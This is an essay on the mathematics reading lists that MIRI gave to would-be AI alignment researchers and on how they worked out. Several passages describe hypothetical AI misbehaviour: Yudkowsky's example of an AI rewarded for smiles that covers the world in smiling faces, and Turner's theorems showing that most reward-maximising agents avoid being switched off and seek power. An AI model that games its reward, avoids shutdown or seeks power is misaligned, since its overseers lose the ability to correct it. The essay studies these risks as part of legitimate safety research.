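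### Why an AI would have to trust its own proofs

The technical argument for studying logic starts from the seed AI, a program that rewrites itself again and again. Even a small chance of error adds up. Suppose that each rewrite has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and the chance that they survive 10,000 rewrites is about 1 in 22,000. Testing can make the error rate smaller, but a proof that no rewrite ever changes the goals would remove the problem.

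Yudkowsky gave Baez an informal reason to hope for this. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he now doesn't want people to die. An AI that understood its own code should likewise refuse a rewrite that would change its goals. When Yudkowsky tried to make the argument formal, he ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

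Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check proofs, and suppose T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "T can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. The proof of this result uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if T can prove S, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to build such sentences.

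1. Suppose T can prove S. Then T can also prove □S → P, since that is what S amounts to.
2. T can check its own proof of S, so it can also prove □S.
3. From these two results T can prove P. T can follow this whole argument itself, so it proves □S → □P.
4. Now add the theorem's assumption, that T proves □P → P. It follows that T proves □S → P.
5. But that is just S. So T has proved S, and by checking that proof it proves □S.
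6. T now has both □S → P and □S, so it proves P.

If a system could prove that all its own proofs are reliable, it would have to prove "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, which is false. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, even if they are.

This would be a problem, for example, for an AI that runs a greenhouse and may do only what it can prove, in T, will keep the plants alive. The AI might consider handing control to a faster successor that will obey the same rule using the same T. The successor will search thousands of heating schedules and choose one.

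1. The old program reads the successor's code. It proves that if the successor chooses schedule 4,012, then T can prove "schedule 4,012 keeps the plants alive". Call the statement in quotation marks A, so the program has □A.
2. To approve the handover, it needs A itself.
3. To get from □A to A, it needs □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if it already proves A.
4. The old program could look for a proof for every schedule in advance. But then it would be doing the successor's work, and there would be little point in having a faster successor.

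Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They refined their work on it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) introduced a draft of about 20,000 words for mathematicians and "the highly mathematically literate". LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, forming a repeating pattern.

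People new to the problem often proposed requiring a safety proof for every rewrite. A defender of the institute replied to one of them that the work had started with this idea, because the hard part is getting the AI to accept such proofs from its successors.

One partial solution gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A program using T₁₀₀ can trust a successor using T₉₉, but after a hundred handovers no weaker system in the sequence is left. Other solutions allow too much trust. Suppose an AI must press a button eventually, but can do so at any time. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait, and the button never gets pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

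Löb's theorem can also help show when programs will cooperate. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C mean "both cooperate". If there is a proof of C, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This gives □C → C. By Löb's theorem, C has a proof, so both programs cooperate. They don't have to be copies of each other, and researchers later extended the result to programs with limited memory and speed. This is probably the most elegant result from agent foundations, the mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would decide, reason about itself and trust its successors.

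The obstacle looks less formidable now. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013. They sketch basic results in which agents that choose the option with the best expected outcome preserve their properties over time. A student who learned logic in 2013 to overcome the obstacle was working on a real problem, but one that arose from demanding complete proof.

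### Helm's course list

A commenter on the 2012 recruiting post suggested that Yudkowsky spend an hour listing the books an ideal collaborator would have read. Seven months later, Helm and some of the institute's interns put together a much more thorough list. It covered 22 subjects, with course numbers at four leading universities, online courses and textbooks. One reader estimated that it amounted to a double degree in mathematics and computer science.

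The order of the subjects follows a plan for building a mind. Helm began with cognitive science, because a builder should know how the human mind, the only existing general intelligence, works. He put heuristics and biases second, because people make mistakes they can't notice. Next came functional programming, discrete mathematics and linear algebra. He compared set theory to learning to read, logic to building words into sentences, and algorithms to building sentences into paragraphs. Several courses on computing and probability followed. Machine learning was seventeenth and artificial intelligence eighteenth. The last four subjects were incompleteness (Gödel's results on what formal systems can't prove), metamathematics, model theory and category theory.

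In Helm's plan, students would study AI on the way to logic. He warned them that the standard AI course wouldn't cover general AI, and that they would have to "go back to mathematics" and build the methods themselves. He hoped the subjects at the end of the plan would help with self-reference. One of them, model theory, studies how a set of axioms relates to the structures in which those axioms are true. Helm imagined someone glancing at the eventual solution and complimenting its author on a nice bit of model theory.

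He preferred discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as whole numbers and networks, to continuous mathematics such as calculus. Computation is discrete, he argued, and most engineers "squander" their studies on higher and higher forms of calculus. This was reasonable for someone who meant to prove theorems about programs. But developers train the leading AI systems of 2026 with calculus. At each step they adjust a neural network's numbers, θ, by a rule like

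θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L measures the network's error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Helm's student would at least have known the linear algebra, which Wang's curriculum lacked, and would have had to take some calculus to get into the other courses.

The argument for functional programming was also about proof. In the more common imperative style, code can have side effects. A function that adds two numbers, for example, might also change a total stored elsewhere. Anyone proving the program correct then has to keep track of everything else that could change the total. A purely functional program avoids this by computing new values without altering old ones. Helm hoped programmers would write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages, and he put a course on checking programs by computer later in the list so that students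 could use what they had learned.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, appears only in the closing line, where Helm told readers to "also look into" it along with formal epistemology, game theory and decision theory. He may have added this line after publication. One of the first commenters complained that the list had no game theory, and Muehlhauser explained in the comments why they had left out formal epistemology, which turns philosophical questions about knowledge into mathematics. If he did add the line later, the original list left out both deep learning and decision theory. The omission of decision theory would be more surprising, since the institute considered it central.

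Helm asked anyone who knew most of this material to write to him or to Malo Bourgon, the project manager. He said that a student at a top university might not feel special, but that the institute rarely heard from such people. This was kinder than the programmer page and more useful, because it is much easier for readers to tell whether they have studied set theory than whether they are brilliant.

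### The readers' objections

The commenter who noted that game theory was missing said the same of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He argued that both would be crucial for an AI that dealt with other agents or tried to satisfy a whole population. He was right, and the omission is hard to defend even under the institute's own plan. Another reader noted that a free online course in game theory had just begun.

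Muehlhauser explained what "mostly a math problem" meant. He conceded that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that researchers would have to turn them into mathematics before solving them. He said this would probably require "new fundamental math", so the institute wanted to hire great mathematicians rather than great programmers. A commenter asked him to stop saying that without justification, arguing that existing mathematics could express most problems and that nobody could predict, in the current "state of utter confusion", that this one would need something as new as category theory had once been. Muehlhauser agreed and deleted the word "fundamental". Another reader advised the institute to invent as little new mathematics as possible if it wanted to win.

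The best reply to the doubters was that only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough for something so dangerous, and that people who weren't mathematicians probably couldn't produce one. This is a reason to hire some mathematicians, but it leaves open what they should work on. It seems odd that the list contained no philosophy courses if most of the problems were still philosophical.

A reader said that researchers needed to study what human values are and how the brain implements them. Helm replied that he would have recommended lots of philosophy and psychology if most of the courses weren't "so horribly wrong". He and Muehlhauser had searched the course handbooks, found only a few courses they could trust, and were sad to have to recommend a blog instead. A mathematician reassured him that younger colleagues already learned a good deal from blogs, including one by the Fields medallist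 Terence Tao.

Somebody else proposed replacing a few of the computing courses with cryptography. Cryptographers try to prove that their systems are secure, which is about as close as any existing field comes to proving that an AI is friendly, and students could see how far the field had got after thousands of person-years of work. This was an excellent suggestion because it would have taught students how a correct proof can still leave out an important attack.

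Much of the discussion, however, was about functional programming. One commenter called Helm's distinction ideology and said it mattered less than a language's complexity. Another complained that functional programs hide the order in which things happen, which makes it hard for humans to find mistakes. A third recalled having to paste the same block of code eight times because his functional language had no other way to do the job. Helm answered, sensibly, that most students would learn imperative programming whatever he told them, so he might as well recommend one course in the alternative.

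The AI researcher Richard Loosemore rejected the whole approach. He expected a workable AI's motives to come from a huge number of weak constraints acting together. Such an AI might be stable and friendly, but nobody could ever prove it. He concluded, "Hence, mathematics is of no use." He went too far, since people need plenty of mathematics to study systems they can't prove things about. But his description is closer to a modern neural network than anything in Helm's list is.

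### The strategy conversation of October 2013

That autumn, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had to defend their choice of people and problems in a long meeting with three sceptics: Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of that meeting.

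Muehlhauser had moved the institute from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He argued that nobody else was going to do the work, and that some strategic questions would only become clear to people who tried to build safe systems. He also said that technical problems attracted academics and "higher-g thinkers" (people with more general intelligence) more easily than strategy did, and he hoped that they would then think about strategy as well. He said the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow AI programs, but he thought a safe AI would need a different architecture from the start, much as engineers design autopilot software differently from ordinary programs. His advice to study logic is easier to defend because he didn't expect the first AGI to be based on logic.

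Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and thought that statistical guarantees could do much of what Yudkowsky wanted from proofs. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistics about repeated draws from the same barrel, and that after 1,000 good draws he would accept that the next had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong. But he argued that an AI's behavior after it becomes superintelligent is not another draw from the same barrel. If programmers reward a weak AI for making people smile, it can only do this by making them happy, and it may succeed 10,000 times. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiling faces and no longer needs to make people happy.

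Steinhardt and Amodei thought this sounded like a badly broken AI that would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood everything perfectly and that only the programmers had been confused about its goal.

Steinhardt's view was closer to what happened. AI companies in 2026 judge their models mainly by testing and monitoring them, and nobody has a proof that a leading model will behave well. Yudkowsky's objection to testing is still good, but proofs about self-rewriting code don't resolve it either, because developers can't yet write down what such a proof should establish about a neural network.

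At one point Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost. "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around," Steinhardt told him. Yudkowsky meant the older kind and was more willing to accept the newer deep networks, which he thought people could inspect. He also said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's internal workings were easier to make transparent. Interpretability researchers are now trying to do roughly that, but neither Nesov's list nor Helm's would have led a student to it.

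Steinhardt had assumed that the institute thought every safe AI would have to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't a big obstacle to AI, and might have a simple solution or never come up. He said he valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", and it was extremely hard to find any part of Friendly AI precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt remembered hearing this several times before and misunderstanding it every time, which puzzled Yudkowsky.

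If Steinhardt could misunderstand it after several conversations, a student reading Helm's list had little chance of understanding it. Helm wrote that a self-improving AI would "need to side-step" Gödel's theorems, and offered his courses as training for people who wanted to help. The institute was choosing problems partly because they would attract mathematicians, who could start work on them. Muehlhauser had proposed this in a 2012 post, where he wanted to show mathematicians "sexy, interesting problems". This can be a good way to start a field, but students deserved to know that a problem's place on the reading list depended on both how neatly it could be stated and how much it mattered.

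Karnofsky wanted the institute to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues in AI and less with whichever academics would pay attention. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky trained himself, and that it had to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Muehlhauser was surprised, since he thought engaging academics was his job. He and Karnofsky disagreed mostly about which academics to engage. Yudkowsky worried that if everyone learned how to build a friendly AI, somebody would use the knowledge to build an unfriendly one first.

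Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagreed about how to get academics interested. Yudkowsky believed he had to do about 80% of the work on a problem before anyone else would do the last 20%. Amodei thought that if someone clearly explained in plain English why the problem mattered, capable people would work out the rest. Yudkowsky expected him to be wrong and said testing the idea would be costly.

### Soares's research guide

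Nate Soares replaced Helm's list in November 2014. Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant. Soares, by then one of the institute's three full-time researchers, included as basics only what a reader needed to understand the institute's current work. He told readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". They could skip what they knew, switch topics if they got bored, and replace any textbook they disliked.

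The basics were set theory, computation and logic, and probability. Short reading lists followed for each area of research, including tiling agents, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of π), and corrigibility (the study of AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off). In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky had given a shutdown button as an example of a good open problem, and Steinhardt had thought it too early to work on. A year later, corrigibility was the easiest area for a newcomer to enter. Soares said it took only "a paper or two" to catch up.

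| Subject | Helm's list, 2013 | Soares's guide, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science; heuristics and biases | The first two courses | Dropped |
| Functional programming | Third course | Dropped |
| Algorithms; numerical analysis; quantum and parallel computing | One course each | Dropped |
| Machine learning | Seventeenth course | Dropped |
| Artificial intelligence | Eighteenth course | Dropped, then restored near the end as a textbook |
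| Set theory; logic; probability | Required | Required |
| Discrete mathematics; linear algebra | Fourth and fifth courses | Optional |
| Program verification; category theory | Required | Optional |
| Model theory | Second-last course | Two chapters, for tiling agents |
| Decision theory | Closing line | A main research area |
| Game theory | Closing line | One textbook, which Soares had not read |
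| Deep learning | Closing line | Absent |

The guide was much easier to use, and it finally gave decision theory its proper place, but it prepared people for one small group's research. A student following Soares could reach the frontier faster than one following Helm, but would have had less other knowledge to use if the research changed direction. Helm's student would have learned some machine learning and cognitive science, which were useful elsewhere. Within two years, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning.

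A programmer who was trying to build an AGI in his spare time complained at once. He described himself as the institute's "nightmare scenario", yet he found its work irrelevant to anything he was doing, and the guide didn't include even a standard AI textbook. He compared research to searching for a route. If every junction has b exits and the goal is k junctions away, a search from the start alone may have to examine about b^k routes. Searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes about 2 × b^(k/2). With ten exits and six junctions, that is

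2 × 10³ = 2,000 instead of 10⁶ = 1,000,000

He wanted theorists to work forwards from first principles, others to work backwards from programs that could run, and each group to correct the other.

Soares answered that the institute was still trying to say what "friendly" meant and wasn't yet looking for a design. For this it helped to imagine a computer with unlimited (though finite) power. In 1950, long before anyone could build a program to beat the world champion, Shannon had described a method that would play perfect chess on such a computer. He hadn't needed the programming tricks of his day. Sotala pointed out that Shannon had still needed to know the rules of chess. If practical AI worked on different principles from those the institute assumed, the institute's theory might never apply to anything.

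In response to the criticism, Soares apologised for how the omission had come across, said that other approaches would need much more modern AI, and soon put the textbook back. His only objection, which was correct, was that nobody needed the textbook to understand what the three of them were doing.

Another commenter compared the institute to a company full of C# programmers, who will naturally tell you how important it is to know C#. Somebody objected that the institute had decided it needed mathematics before it hired mathematicians. Both can be true, since people hired for their mathematics will tend to find mathematical problems. A reader who had been to graduate school in physics remembered a friend who wrote down an idealised set of axioms for field theories and proved that any theory satisfying them had many useful properties, only to learn from his supervisor that the only such theory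 was the trivial one.

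## What became of people who followed the mathematics lists

Soares followed Helm's course list himself before he replaced it. In 2013 he was a programmer at Google in Seattle, aged about 24, with degrees in computer science and economics. He had wanted to save the world since he was fourteen. At university he had decided against mathematics because he thought saving the world would take charisma, an understanding of the economy and a reliable income. Then he read the Sequences, started donating to the institute, and bought the textbooks.

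### Nate Soares's eighteen weeks

Between 11 August and 12 December 2013, Soares studied for a little under 500 hours, before work, at lunch, in the evenings and for most of each weekend. He started seven books and finished five. The five covered the first two subjects on Helm's list (cognitive science, and heuristics and biases), then category theory, set theory, and computability and logic. He also read half of a text on model theory and half of one on the logic of provability, which includes Löb's theorem. When he got stuck, he restated the problem in his own words, and if that failed, he asked strangers on a mathematics website.

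Soares also reviewed the books on LessWrong as he read them. In *Book Review* (2013), on Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, he wrote that he wasn't sure how useful raw set theory was in AI research, and guessed that logic, model theory and provability mattered more. Muehlhauser replied that Soares's reviews were "badass" and pointed him to texts on provability. Others close to the research suggested more texts, and Soares was soon following these recommendations as much as the list.

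The institute invited him to the first two days of a workshop that December, with the option of staying if things went well. He stayed, and helped the logician Benja Fallenstein find a new result about tiling agents. Within a few weeks he was an unpaid research associate. He became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014 and executive director on 1 June 2015. By his own count he wrote twelve papers in his first year or so, nine of them as the main author, and compiled the guide that replaced Helm's list.

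Because of the studying, he lost some weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and his work at Google slipped from excellent to good. He later said that the first two books had little to do with the institute's research, although the one on biases had helped him personally. He left both subjects out of his own guide.

His story is good evidence that an able programmer could reach the edge of this small field in four months. It is weaker evidence about beginners, since he had won regional mathematics competitions at school and had been teaching himself functional programming since 2008. It is also weak evidence that the mathematics was worth learning for its own sake, because the organisation that promoted him had also written the list. By 2026 his job had changed completely. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports his appearance with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner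 at a summit for chief executives, which gives some support to the student who thought he would need charisma.

### Alex Turner's reading and his theorems

Alex Turner began a PhD in computational chemistry in Oregon in autumn 2016. He moved to AI safety in 2018, and would rather have been expelled than miss an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. That year, in *Becoming Stronger*, he started reviewing textbooks as part of what he called his journey through the institute's research guide. He began with Halmos, went on to the AI textbook that Soares had restored after readers complained, and then read linear algebra, statistics and analysis, at about a book a month. He later added topology, functional analysis, Euclid, economics and *The Manga Guide to Physiology*. In the comments on his first review, *Set Up for Success*, a reader offered to write explanations of any mathematics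 that LessWrong members requested.

Turner found that he got better at reading equations and writing proofs, but forgot perhaps 95% of the definitions and theorems. Real analysis was an exception, because he used it regularly in his research. In early 2020 an interviewer asked him to compute an integral that a good high-school student could do. He couldn't do it, failed the interview, and went back to studying algebraic topology. He eventually solved his retention problem with flashcards, which he reviewed for about half an hour a day.

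His first substantial research, in 2018, was a way to stop an AI from causing large side effects. The AI loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of made-up goals:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the AI could do on goal i afterwards. A robot that pushes a crate into a corner and can never get it out can no longer achieve any goal that needs the crate elsewhere, so it receives a penalty even if nobody told it that crates matter.

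The same idea led to his best-known work. People worried about AI had long argued informally that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Turner wanted to prove it. His argument works roughly like this:

1. A robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to its being switched off for good. The right path leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever room it chooses.
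2. Assign four different rewards to the four possible endings. There are 24 ways to do this.
3. In 6 of them the largest reward is for being switched off. In the other 18 it is for one of the rooms.
4. So a robot that always gets the most reward it can will turn right under three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are.

He also defined power, as the reward an agent could collect from a situation s, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

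POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can get from s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ, and the fraction converts it to an average per step. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average value of the largest of three random numbers, and being switched off has a power of 0.5. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave the paper a spotlight in 2021. His thesis contained 281 theorems.

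In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) was proud of the mathematics he had learned but critical of his reasons for learning it. He had wanted to catch up with people like Yudkowsky and Christiano, who knew so much about so many fields, and felt he was "in the red" until he did. A list of prerequisites also gave him a clear next step. In the summer of 2019, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that he sketch the alignment problem from end to end. Turner felt unready and returned to more comfortable work because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". He thought he should have stopped working on side effects and power-seeking much earlier, and called his side-effects method "pointless for AGI alignment".

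One commenter defended the power-seeking work and had often recommended the paper to researchers at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older informal essays. Turner asked whether anybody could imagine a future historian writing that alignment might not have been solved without the work, and the commenter said they could.

By October 2024 Turner had a more serious objection to his theorems. They are about agents that maximise a reward function perfectly, and they treat the reward as the agent's goal. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a neural network during training, and the network may end up with quite different aims, or with several that guide it in different situations. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people. Another weakness is that the argument counts reward functions, which developers don't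 choose at random. The proofs are still correct, but it is unclear whether the theorems describe any existing AI systems.

### From theorems to experiments

Turner began to change direction early in 2022, when Quintin Pope, another researcher, asked him why neuroscientists don't stimulate their own brains' reward centres, since they know how. The two developed a theory that both people and AI systems have many small motives that different situations bring out. At the end of that year Turner gave up theory for experiments. AI was advancing quickly, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at the institute, persuaded him that the way to win people over was to do something they couldn't do and then explain how.

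Turner's team began with a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese. They recorded its internal activity with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference while it was running. The mouse then ignored the cheese. They went on to do something similar to GPT-2-XL, an early language model, with pairs of words:

new activity = old activity + c × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")

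The number c sets the strength of the push, which made the model's text more positive without retraining. Dozens of other papers followed. Turner joined Google DeepMind, where he has also worked on training models to give the same answer whether or not a user adds flattery or a misleading hint.

His most widely used idea, which came after 281 theorems, involves one subtraction and one addition of vectors. The other mathematics may still have helped, because someone who thinks easily in high-dimensional spaces is more likely to try such a thing. But linear algebra was by far the most relevant subject he had read, although Soares's guide had listed it as optional.

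David Udell took up the same books in 2022. In *Math Upskilling Notes*, Udell (2022) worked through set theory, linear algebra and probability, and credited the mathematics blogging of Soares and Turner, among others, as his inspiration. He later co-authored the GPT-2-XL work with Turner and others. Soares's reviews had helped to inspire Turner's, which in turn helped to inspire Udell's, though none of the three had a formal duty to teach the others.

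### Logical Induction and what else the mathematics produced

The best-known result of the institute's mathematical programme is *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Critch and Soares, published in 2016. It deals with logical uncertainty, one of the topics in Soares's guide. For example, in standard probability theory, the probability that some extremely distant digit of π is a 7 has to be 0 or 1, since the digit follows from the definition of π. A reasoner who can't compute that far ought to say 10%, and the paper defines what it means to assign such probabilities well.

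Imagine a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the market's probability for that statement. Every day a computer publishes a few more proved theorems. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. The market reasons well, according to the definition, if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that the market kept charging 30 cents for "this digit is a 7" on more and more distant digits. A simple program could sell one share in each. It would take in 30 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of

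$0.30 − 0.10 × $1 = $0.20 per share

Its profits would grow forever, so a market that meets the definition must bring the price down towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits. Garrabrant and his colleagues described an algorithm for running such a market. Each day it calculates what a growing collection of traders would do at every possible set of prices, then picks prices at which those traders together can't make a significant profit.

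From this one condition they proved that the prices settle down, eventually obey the laws of probability, and reflect patterns among theorems long before anyone proves the individual cases. The prices also come to imply near certainty that the market's own axioms won't lead to a contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even one far too long to check. Gödel's results prevent the market from proving that its axioms are consistent, but it can bet that they are. This is a much better answer to the problem of self-trust than a chain of ever weaker proof systems. However, the algorithm is far too slow to run on any interesting question, and no AI company uses it.

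Later work went in several directions. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) picks out two frameworks as the institute's most interesting public research of that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a whole set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable one:

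choose the action a that maximises the minimum, over distributions p in the set, of the expected reward of a

Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the chance of drought is 10% or 60%. One crop earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, so its expected value is either 90 or 40. Another earns 55 in any year. The rule picks the second crop. The 2026 paper on learning agents, which used Newcomb's problem, tests an agent built on this theory, so at least one line of the old programme has been implemented in working code.

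### The institute's own verdicts

By 2017 the institute's new main project was to find different foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than networks trained by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that Helm's student would have needed calculus for). It kept most of this work secret. In December 2020 Soares announced that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. The institute spent slightly over $7.4 million that year.

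This was about the newer and more engineering-heavy project, though people sometimes quote it as the institute's verdict on its mathematics. MIRI gave its verdict on agent foundations in June 2024, when it announced that Garrabrant's team would leave at the end of the month. It praised their "stellar work", but Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected research of this kind to produce significant results in time. In a late 2023 poll, the institute's researchers had given a median forecast of nine years until AGI. The leadership considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as an independent group under the institute's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

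Abram Demski was one of those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month, that the decision and then the job search had taken up much of his research time that year, and that readers could support him through small monthly payments. He continued his research, and *Understanding Trust*, on agents that preserve their properties over time, appeared the following year. But a guide that prepared people for the work of one small group carried this risk, and less than ten years after Soares published it, the group was no longer part of the institute.

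Duncan Sabien, who works for the institute, gave a warmer assessment in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, speaking only for himself. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it produced good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. He also thought a more ambitious research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. He was answering a question about how the institute could tell whether a project had achieved its goal and whether the goal was valuable. His reply describes real influence on other researchers, but the programme's goal was to make an advanced AI safe.

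His view and the leadership's are compatible. The research could have been a good bet in 2014 and still have been too slow by 2024, when its backers expected to have much less time. The 2024 announcement doesn't claim that the mathematics was mistaken.

MIRI has concentrated on the public and policymakers since 2023, when Malo Bourgon, once the contact for Helm's students, became its chief executive. In late 2026 it was publishing memos on China's attitude to AI treaties and on whether anybody could unplug a rogue AI, and giving away 1,000 electronic copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It still advises newcomers, and on 9 September 2026 its Technical Governance Team announced new reading lists on the *MIRI TGT Blog*, this time for people who want to research how governments could limit AI, for example by verifying what computer chips are being used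 for. The institute asked for programmers in 2002, mathematicians in 2013 and governance researchers in 2026.

### Whether to finish the list

By 2022 enough people had tried the lists that others were warning against them. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) lists as its seventh trap spending too long on fundamental mathematics and computer science, for example by trying to complete all of the institute's recommended courses. That takes years, whereas a newcomer could get close to the frontier in six months to a year. The post recommends learning four subjects very well (linear algebra, the differentiation half of multivariable calculus, probability and basic machine learning) and picking up anything else when a problem requires it.

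It also advises against finishing a second list, *Study Guide*, by the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth covers programming, physics, economics, biology, control theory and much more, and tells readers to study a lot. He argues that if a field's usual tools were enough to solve its hardest problem, somebody would have solved it already, so the missing tools probably have to come from elsewhere. Since nobody knows where, he recommends learning a little about as many things as possible. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on each of them. He would happily skip the standard courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, which he finds mostly useless in practice.

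Wentworth says the guide reflects his own path and isn't for everyone. When a reader asked how long it would take, he said most of it had taken him five or six years, from late high school to the end of college, and that nobody could shorten that by more than a year or two without much better study materials. One commenter called the list too big for anyone to cover in a reasonable time and advised finding an established mentor instead. Another came back four years later, realised he had studied nearly everything on it, and said he had yet to see whether it worked.

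The two posts disagree partly about how much time is left. One commenter on the seven traps thought AGI might be two or three years away. Two years of preparation would then use up

2/3 = 67% of the time available, compared with 2/10 = 20% if it is ten years away

Another reader objected that many important contributors had PhDs, and that new ideas often come from people with a wide and deep education. Nobody had come close to solving alignment, so nobody could say how much knowledge it took. This is a fair objection to the claim about the frontier, since someone can reach the frontier quickly and have nothing new to add.

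Soares's career supports the shorter route. He read about a third of Helm's subjects, left the list when people closer to the research suggested something better, and had a workshop to prepare for. Turner studied far more, and his main regret is that he studied in order to catch up. He retained what he used, which is consistent with the seven-traps post. The theory that led him to his experiments drew on psychology and neuroscience, which seems to support Wentworth. But Turner came to it through a conversation with Pope about a specific puzzle, one he would not have found in any of the textbooks on the institute's lists.

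Less famous students mostly took some material from each list. *A few thoughts on my self-study for alignment research* describes picking whatever sounded interesting from both the institute's guide and Wentworth's. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes a trainee research engineer who had expected to need a full linear algebra course before using the software for building neural networks. That was "very far from true", although the algebra was useful later. The trainee had cut many unnecessary prerequisites from the plan with help from advisers, which a reading list can't provide.

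MIRI had reached a similar view. Its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for local research groups, warns readers not to think of research as "study, then contribute". There is always more to read, and it is hard to know in advance how much is enough, so people can prepare forever. The guide suggests writing down what one is confused about, choosing the most interesting question, and reading papers only when they are needed to answer it. Most newcomers would do better with this approach and the four core subjects than with either long list. Wentworth's guide best suits a fast learner who is still at university and would enjoy the courses anyway.

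### The value of mathematical training once AI proves theorems

All these people learned mathematics when only humans could prove difficult theorems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates the proof-checking language Lean to 2013, the year of Helm's list. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean, and that the mathematicians working on a rival approach had also used it.

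This badly weakens one part of the old advice. The institute wanted olympiad medallists because they could prove things quickly, as Herreshoff could. A student who learns logic today mainly to be fast at proofs will be much slower than software. But Yudkowsky had expected nearly all the difficulty to lie in finding the right theorem to prove, and if he was right, AI has so far taken over the easier part of the job.

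Turner's theorems show why the larger part still matters. Lean could have checked all 281 and found no errors, because his later objection was to the assumption that a trained system's goal is its reward. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still need some mathematics to decide whether the definitions describe the AI they are worried about.

They don't need to read the whole proof. Suppose that a computer-checked proof runs to 10 million lines. At a line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take

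10,000,000 / 28,800 ≈ 347 days

A mathematician can read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are short, and leave the rest to the computer. Safety researchers can't do this yet, because nobody has written down a statement about a neural network that would mean it is safe. The Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, had a precise statement long before anyone solved it.

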